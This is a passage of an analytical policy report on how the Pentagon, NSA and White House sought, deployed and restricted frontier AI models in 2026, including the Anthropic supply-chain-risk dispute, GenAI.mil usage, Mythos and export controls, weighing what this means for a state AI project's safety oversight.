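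| Project Grant | Deterring enemies through "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth gave the projects six months, until July 9, to have their intended users give a first demonstration. Every service, command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

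Other rules cover the whole department. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. New commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and the department is to make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Future funding for AI systems will depend mainly on how much people use them and how much they help missions. A manager who withholds a model until the safety results are in will have no usage to report, so the funding rule rewards early use even if nobody has a sunk-cost bias.

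Hegseth also gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. These terms let the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever limits the developer would prefer. The department had accepted Anthropic's limits in a July 2025 contract (University of Oxford, 2026), and the new policy led to the dispute between them. Defense One (2026) explains that an AI system would now have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a special, higher one.

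A state project would not need these terms, because it has no outside developer. But its safety team might ask soldiers not to use a model for something legal, which is the kind of request Hegseth rejects. The word "lawful" would not help the team much, because it describes the use, and a legal mission can still rely on a model with a hidden fault.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

In the memorandum's most quoted sentence, Hegseth tells the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough" are greater than those of "imperfect alignment." CNAS interprets "alignment" here as the alignment of AI models. If that is right, the Pentagon has knowingly accepted models with somewhat wrong goals, which would strongly support the objection.

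Hegseth probably used "alignment" in a more ordinary sense, to mean getting every office to agree. He never defines the word, and the sentence comes under the heading "Speed Wins", just before an order to measure how fast projects deploy. He repeated the idea three days later in a speech at SpaceX. In the official transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he complains about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", then says that moving too slowly is worse than imperfect alignment. He uses the word this way elsewhere, for instance when he orders existing AI guidance to align with the memorandum.

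Two facts support CNAS's reading: AI researchers have used "alignment" in their own sense for years, and some of the officials carrying out the strategy came from technology companies. A drafter could have had both meanings in mind. Still, the sentence is too ambiguous to show that anyone at the Pentagon weighed the danger of misaligned AI and decided to accept it. The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive testing requirements is better evidence, because it could affect safety whichever meaning Hegseth intended.

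### What changed from 2024 to 2026

Pentagon leaders urged faster AI adoption well before this administration. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) was subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage". In October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which told defense and intelligence agencies to use AI more and warned that the country could otherwise lose ground to its competitors.

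Biden paired this with safeguards. An accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, it required agencies to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train the people operating it. The memorandum also directed the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, to seek voluntary tests of new frontier models before release.

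President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. The memorandum that replaced it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

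This is a fair description of the priorities, but Trump did not drop safety altogether. One of the four pillars of his policy is assurance, which requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The policy defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Trump also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and a new policy on governing AI within 90 days, but the old guidance lapsed immediately.

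The clause that may matter most for a state project requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a model that people depend on for missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is understandable, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a war. But if the same principle applied inside a state project, a safety team that found a serious fault in a model already in the field would need the agencies' agreement to withdraw or retrain it. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

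Outside groups read the memorandum differently. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire technical experts. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as "lip service". The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The commanders who want to use a model will therefore also answer for whether it was safe to use.

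### The Navy's version

In July 2026 Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, approved a seven-page Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence. According to DefenseScoop (2026), it contains more than a dozen instructions and creates an AI War Council. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the council would choose which uses come first and approve in advance any wartime changes to the rules on classification, data sharing and deployment. The Navy would judge itself by "Mean Time to Effect", the time between collecting a piece of data and acting on it. The strategy also repeats Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment, in a passage on treating organizational hurdles as if the country were at war.

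The Navy wants to run language models and agents on warships and with Marine units, even when an enemy has cut their communications. During such a cutoff, a safety team could not monitor, repair or switch off the model until communications were restored.

The Navy's seven-page strategy took more than a year to write, so the work began before Hegseth's January memorandum. That suggests some real interest within the Navy, but the slow drafting is at odds with the strategy's emphasis on moving faster.

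### Who uses GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the one pace-setting project with public results. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Early users had mixed reactions, according to DefenseScoop (2026), but all the services later made it their preferred platform. By April, staff had built 100,000 agents on it. In May, Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee in *On Science and Technology Posture* that more than 1.4 million people had used it and entered over 65 million prompts. He suggested that no advanced AI platform had spread faster or more widely in the federal government.

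Those figures work out to about 46 prompts per person over five months, or roughly two a week. In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users, citing the department's chief technology officer. That claim is doubtful, because even one prompt per user each working day would total more than 30 million a month, and the average up to May was 13 million. The 1.5 million is probably the number of people who had ever logged in.

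A September count looks more realistic. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, Harper (2026) quotes James Mazol, Michael's deputy, as saying that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million used it nearly every day. Those near-daily users make up one in six of the department's staff. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, reports an official figure that exceeds Mazol's total, so it cannot be right if he was counting the same thing.

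The platform runs on an unclassified network, and people use it mostly to draft reports and write code rather than for operations. Michael's best example is the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where nine writers produced an operations order in six weeks instead of the usual six to nine months. But the order was for an exercise, and Michael does not tell Congress how good it was.

Office work still uses chips. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, said that the spread of AI "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and that the department did not have enough computing power. He wants staff to use models no larger than each job requires. This supports the part of the objection about agency use competing with safety research for chips. In a state project, hundreds of thousands of people drafting memos could cause a shortage even before any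 general asked to use the AI for a mission.

### Late models and missed demonstrations

The Department of War has struggled to meet Hegseth's 30-day rule. In his January speech he promised that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. It arrived on August 31, seven months late, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT arrived the same day. The department had announced ChatGPT's addition in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, about two months after the platform opened. It then spent months on security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

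The department also missed the July deadline for the first demonstrations and said nothing about the projects' status, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, and no other account confirms the missed deadline. Some projects may have shown results in secret. But the department eagerly publicizes its user numbers, so it would presumably have publicized successful demonstrations too.

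Delays like these are normal for the Pentagon. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 2024 and 2025 that the department had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up weapons programs, and that development was still slow. Those audits covered expensive weapons in general, not AI. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which none of the department's decision makers reported getting software authorized in under six months.

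Meanwhile, the offices that test whether systems work have shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the independent operational test office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Responsible AI Office, which had begun to build better tests for AI, also lost staff. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but the department missed the deadlines and had set up none of them by August.

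The military used a frontier model in combat despite these gaps. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, a targeting system, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. In the latest public test of Maven, in 2024, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. It may have improved a lot since then, but nobody outside the program can tell. Central Command's use of Claude is also evidence against the prediction that commanders would be the slowest to adopt AI, although military doctrine still leaves it to a commander to approve each strike.

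### Why leaders had to order it

Hegseth used his SpaceX speech to warn officials who got in the way: "You want to block? You can work somewhere else." The threat suggests that some of the department was reluctant. The directives fit Posen's theory of civilian intervention. They also fit Michael's argument in the department's defense that the Pentagon has historically used too little AI, as described by Annett and Giordano, who write for the National Defense University. Hegseth has now gone further and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners received new deadlines on December 2, two months after he announced the idea.

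Reluctance to adopt AI in the Pentagon seems to lie mostly in the middle, among the offices that authorize software, release data and write contracts. Half a million people chose to use GenAI.mil almost daily, and Central Command used a frontier model in war. A state project would therefore face demand from above and below, with only those offices in between, which Hegseth's orders aim to weaken.

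Critics and defenders disagree more about the solution than about this diagnosis. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, and CNAS calls the urgency appropriate. *The Last Supper Is Over* (Sankar, 2026) welcomes Hegseth's speech as the start of a new era, but Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells Maven to the military. Inkstick objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability. This objection is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how much AI helps missions. But Kane and Chaudhry's evidence on testing suggests that the department is much better equipped to count users than to find out whether a model can be trusted.

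Hegseth and Trump both want the government to catch up with ordinary customers, so their directives have less bearing on unfinished models than they first appear to. Hegseth's 30 days begin when a company releases a model to the public, after it has decided that the model is ready. Trump likewise wants to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. A state project might never release its models to the public, so someone would have to choose another starting point for the 30 days, and the agencies would have good reason to suggest the day training ends.

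The Pentagon's slowness would not necessarily help the safety team either. Authorizing software for a network mainly means checking whether it would make the network less secure. It does not establish whether a model gives accurate answers or pursues the goals its makers intended. The Pentagon may have learned nothing more about Grok's accuracy or goals during the seven months it waited for authorization.

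## How defense and intelligence agencies sought frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract in January 2026, after his department had spent months pressing Anthropic to accept them. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side contested.

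### The limits Anthropic kept

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users were already permissive. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition because it could not see what military users typed and could not change or switch off a model after delivering it.

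The department had seemed content with this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. But when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil that autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In February a Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted mass surveillance or weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The argument was therefore mostly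 about who should decide how Claude could be used. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions if the department telephoned for permission in real time. If so, the officials' objection is understandable, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a supplier's permission.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", barring it from defense work as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

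This is the closest real case to the one the objection describes. A developer said its model was not ready for a particular military use, and the department did not dispute the technical judgment but insisted on being free to use the model that way. However, the department was demanding a contractual right, and nothing in the court record shows that it had an autonomous weapon ready to use Claude.

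Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and formally signed it on March 3. The department evidently still wanted the model. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

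### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticizing them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

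The other case, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In its order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court gave heavy weight to the war then under way with Iran. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

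Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains how the two rulings can coexist. The majority read the 2018 law as covering "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not access a delivered model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department could not rely forever on systems "trapped in amber." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas had made the same point in May, saying everyone knew the department would need a different model within three months. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

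On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar panels before. If the court declines, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

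Under the majority's reasoning, training a model to refuse some tasks can count as denying its function, even if the developer's intentions are good. By the same reasoning, a developer that retrains a model to correct a dangerous behavior may also be creating a supply chain risk. The court did not have to consider such a case, but a department that disliked a safety correction could cite the opinion.

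### Venezuela and Iran

American special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters said it could not verify the report (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment on any specific operation, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'*.

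The government's legal papers are better evidence than the newspaper reports. In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology in "warfighting systems" during active operations. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, describes an executive asking about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record connect the episode to the Maduro raid. Claude therefore very probably had some part in the raid, but nobody has established what it did. "Used" could mean that it summarized background reports or that it helped plan the assault.

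Michael took the executive's question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. So the raid is evidence that the military wanted to use a frontier model in a real mission, but not that an agency overcame a developer's resistance.

The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. Three people familiar with Maven, Palantir's targeting system, told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was providing targets and priorities in real time. Two of them said that most parts of the military used Claude and Maven daily, and that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026)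 reprints the report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, confirmed only that his forces used "advanced AI tools" and that humans made the final decisions. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name any system.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped the United States strike ten times as many targets in the war's first 24 hours as would once have been possible. Claude's contribution is much less clear. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the model as an add-on. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any language model, and Claude apparently helps operators use those parts rather than recommending targets itself. If so, Kane and Chaudhry overstate Claude's role when they describe it as generating and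 prioritizing the targets.

During the campaign, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the town of Minab. A preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that American intelligence had missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners select targets faster than they could check them. No public evidence connects Claude to the mistake, but a model working exactly as its makers intended could contribute to such an error by leaving people less time to notice outdated data.

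The president wanted Claude gone but still gave the military months to remove it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Kahn, a researcher who studies how people come to trust machines too much, calls software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating". She says operators have learned Claude's typical mistakes and may keep looking for those while its replacement makes different ones. This kind of dependence, which developed within about a year, would make it hard for a state project to withdraw a faulty model.

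### Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave only selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) collects the test results. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, it produced a complete working attack on a difficult Linux target in less than a day for under $2,000. In separate tests, Britain's AI Security Institute found that it solved 73% of expert-level tasks that no earlier model had solved. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

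Some specialists thought the alarm was excessive. A researcher with early access told Reuters in May that AI that could hunt for vulnerabilities had existed for "months if not years". That may be true of finding flaws, but completing the simulated attack was new.

The NSA was reportedly one of the roughly 40 organizations that received the first version of Mythos, according to Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. By about April 17, ten days after the announcement, news reports said that the agency had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was telling the courts at the time that it could not trust Anthropic. The department had made an exception to its own ban so that the agency could have Mythos.

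That exception is the best evidence of agency demand in this episode, because the department undermined its own legal argument to get a particular model, whereas officials who praise new technology in speeches give up nothing. Lin cited the government's interest in Mythos as a reason to doubt that it really considered Anthropic a saboteur.

In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model and helped set it up. According to Curry, the agency first tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive work.

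Some outlets slightly overstated the Financial Times report when they repeated it. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, for example, implies that attacks were already under way, which the Financial Times had not established. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. As of August, officials still described the agency's use of Mythos as experimental, according to a New York Times account cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency was testing the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Live offensive use is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't confirm it.

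Anthropic also had reasons to welcome these stories. It had just filed confidentially for an initial public offering at a valuation near $1 trillion, and news that a leading spy agency wanted its product despite a ban was valuable publicity. The reports also helped it in court. These benefits don't show who spoke to the newspapers, and the NSA could easily have denied a false story, but they are a reason to be careful about claims that Mythos was indispensable.

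The NSA's quick adoption of Mythos reflects Anthropic's eagerness to sell it as well as the agency's own demand for it. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no charge to its national security customers. A state project would have nothing to sell, but its director might be just as keen to show what the model could do.

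The reports say little about whether helping the NSA slowed Anthropic's safety work. Six engineers are a small loss to a company with annual revenue heading toward $50 billion, and no report says that they came from safety research or that the agency took scarce chips. Anthropic may also have learned very little about its models' faults from classified use. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, a monitor assigns risk scores to users' requests, but the company can't see the scores or the requests. A developer may never hear of a fault unless someone at an agency reports it.

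### "Access to all the models"

Other agencies also wanted Mythos. On June 10, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were clamoring for new AI tools, while the White House had not said whether they could use Mythos. Theories of rivalry between services predict this kind of demand after one agency gets a special exception, although the publicity around Mythos would have attracted requests anyway.

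Later that month, parts of the NSA itself lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The cause was a dispute over export controls between the administration and Anthropic. The NSA, perhaps the agency that most wanted the model, regained access a short time later, after the administration lifted its restrictions.

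In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. His on-the-record statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous reports. But as Defense One points out, "access" could mean running a model on government systems, using it through a company's service, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not specify which models the agency already had. He said people would always have to check that its use of AI complied with the law.

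By then, the NSA had a second role. Under a June executive order, its director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for a voluntary program in which companies give the government access up to 30 days before wider release. The NSA therefore helps decide which models the government sees early, while also wanting to use the best hacking models itself. Based on the distinction between improving and displacing a mission, a signals intelligence agency would be expected to want early access for itself and delay for everyone else. Kosiba's statement fits the desire for early access, and the NSA's reported request that companies pause their cryptography research may fit the desire for delay.

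### How long the agencies waited

The dates are rough but allow some comparison. The last column of the table shows the time from the agency's access to the first reported work connected with real missions.

| Model | First available | Agency access | Wait for access | From access to reported mission work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Public, March 2023 | 2024 | 9 to 21 months | Less than a year |
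| Claude Gov | Made for agencies, March 2025 | March 2025 | None | At most 10 months (Venezuela) or 12 (Iran) |
| Mythos Preview | Selected organizations, April 7, 2026 | By about April 17, 2026 | 10 days or less | About 7 weeks, to preparation for offensive work |
| GPT-5.6 | Public, July 2026 | Federal customers, August 2026 | Less than 2 months | None reported |

The first row is based on the D.C. Circuit's statement that the department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", which might mean anything from translation to planning a raid. The second is based on the assumption that the military used Claude Gov in Venezuela and Iran. Press reports also appear after the events they describe, so the true intervals in the last column could be shorter. The interval for Mythos ends with preparation because nobody has confirmed a mission.

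Despite these reservations, the wait for access seems to have fallen from about a year to about a week for a model that was unusually good at the agency's own work. Grok's late arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that the wait fell much less for office work. An agency that wants a model badly enough can apparently get around procedures that delay other agencies.

The Financial Times report came about 59 days after the announcement of Mythos, or roughly a sixth of a one-year lead. A state project's customers might not wait that long. Anthropic chose the day outsiders first got Mythos, but agencies represented inside a state project would know about a model during its training and could start preparing then.

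As with the historical cases, the record is probably skewed, because newspapers would be unlikely to report on an agency that quietly gave up on a frontier model.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese military

China's armed forces have shown similar interest in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on January 20, 2025. In February the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military support vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

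Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. Its reporters saw a dozen tenders that year from People's Liberation Army (PLA) units that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. The security company Recorded Future judged in *Artificial Eyes* (2025) that the PLA had quickly adopted DeepSeek's models and was probably using them for intelligence.

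The records support the claim of immediate demand in a second country with a very different government, but they don't establish operational use. Tenders show what a military wants to buy and are poor evidence of what it uses. Reuters could not determine whether all the products existed, and a university's description of its own simulation is much weaker evidence than a field trial.

They also don't show whether the PLA could overcome a reluctant developer, because once DeepSeek has published a model, the PLA can download it without the company's consent. The speed of Chinese adoption does weaken one part of the objection. The PLA was already adopting the best domestic models within weeks, so it had less room to speed up in response to American use.

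### A supplier that can refuse

Anthropic could afford to lose its $200 million Pentagon contract. Spread evenly over two years, the contract was worth $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of the $10.9 billion in revenue that Curry says the company projected for the second quarter of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat, since the company estimated that it could lose billions if customers with government contracts stayed away. Refusing also brought it admirers. The D.C. Circuit noted in April that Amodei had told employees the public saw them as "the heroes" and that their app had reached second place in Apple's store. A state project has no other customers and no consumer app, so its director would depend entirely on the officials he was refusing.

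Staff on a state project would find it hard to repeat Anthropic's legal victory. Judge Lin ruled for the company largely because the First Amendment protects its public criticism of the government. She also wrote that the government may restrict its own employees' speech in ways it cannot restrict the general public's. Researchers on a classified project who objected to a mission would have weaker rights, and they could not tell the press what the mission was.

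Competition between suppliers helped the Pentagon in a way that a state project would not. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Curry, and Live in the Future later counted eight companies supplying AI for its "AI-first" force. One company's refusal therefore could not delay the Pentagon for long. If a single project held all the country's frontier models, the agencies would have no other supplier, and a refusal that the president supported would stop them. Aschenbrenner sees the same advantage in a merged project, but for training models rather than using them.

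The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's position. It argues that a company may turn down the military's business, but can't become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations, because officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war. This is a serious argument against letting a company decide, but it is much weaker inside a state project, where the person asking for more time would also be a public official answering to the same president as the generals.

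Anthropic never refused the NSA what it most wanted. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations, and it withheld Mythos from the public because criminals might misuse it, a concern that did not apply to a friendly spy agency. In the 2026 dispute, Anthropic refused two uses that the Pentagon denied wanting. A developer would face a much harder test if it refused to let the NSA use a working hacking model because its safety team had not finished with it. No developer is publicly known to have tried this.

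## How intelligence agencies and the White House slowed frontier AI in 2026

In 2026 the government also repeatedly asked or ordered developers to withhold models and research from others. These requests and orders are the best recent evidence that security officials can slow AI down. They count only partly against the objection, because an agency can delay everyone else's access to a model while using it.

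### The June order and the secret framework

On June 2, President Trump signed an order to give the government early access to models that are good at hacking. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, requires officials to build a classified set of tests for models' hacking ability. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license.

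Developers can decline to share a model but can't stop the NSA from labeling it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides this with a test developers "can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

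The 30 days could also give the agencies early use of a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the window gives agencies time to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. The NSA could use a model to look for software flaws before most defenders had the same tool. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the window, but the public can't see whether any exist.

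Officials finished the program's framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On August 4 they showed it to more than ten companies. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American models that anyone can download, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The exemption is a large gap if the purpose is to keep dangerous tools from criminals, though open American models may not yet be good enough at hacking to matter.

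Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone found a safety problem later. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, went further and said that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a national security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards, but the framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) listed its gaps in *The Many Open Questions*.

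### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring one company, Anthropic, to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

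On June 26 the department let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again. It had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a model would reach the wrong people, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

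The suspension lasted 19 days, about 5% of a one-year lead, and did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, which the agency badly wanted, because Commerce, a civilian department, used its legal authority to suspend the model. This is evidence against the claim that agencies always get their way, although nobody has shown that Commerce meant to include the NSA, and the agency soon had the model back.

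Officials may have had other motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary, after-the-fact licensing, and raises the suspicion that officials were using it to hurt Anthropic, which they were already fighting over military safeguards. That suspicion is reasonable, since a court later found that other officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. But spite can't easily explain the administration's pressure on OpenAI, which had no such dispute. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, because of this pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default".

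The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary program had in practice become involuntary preapproval. A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying the government did not approve private companies' releases. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites two people who said the administration was now choosing who got early access, which companies used to decide themselves. The official may have been right about the law, but the companies acted as though they needed permission.

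### The request to pause work on encryption

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An AI model that found a shortcut could eventually let its user read private messages or forge digital signatures. The NSA both breaks encryption and protects US systems that rely on it, so such a discovery would be both an opportunity and a threat for the agency.

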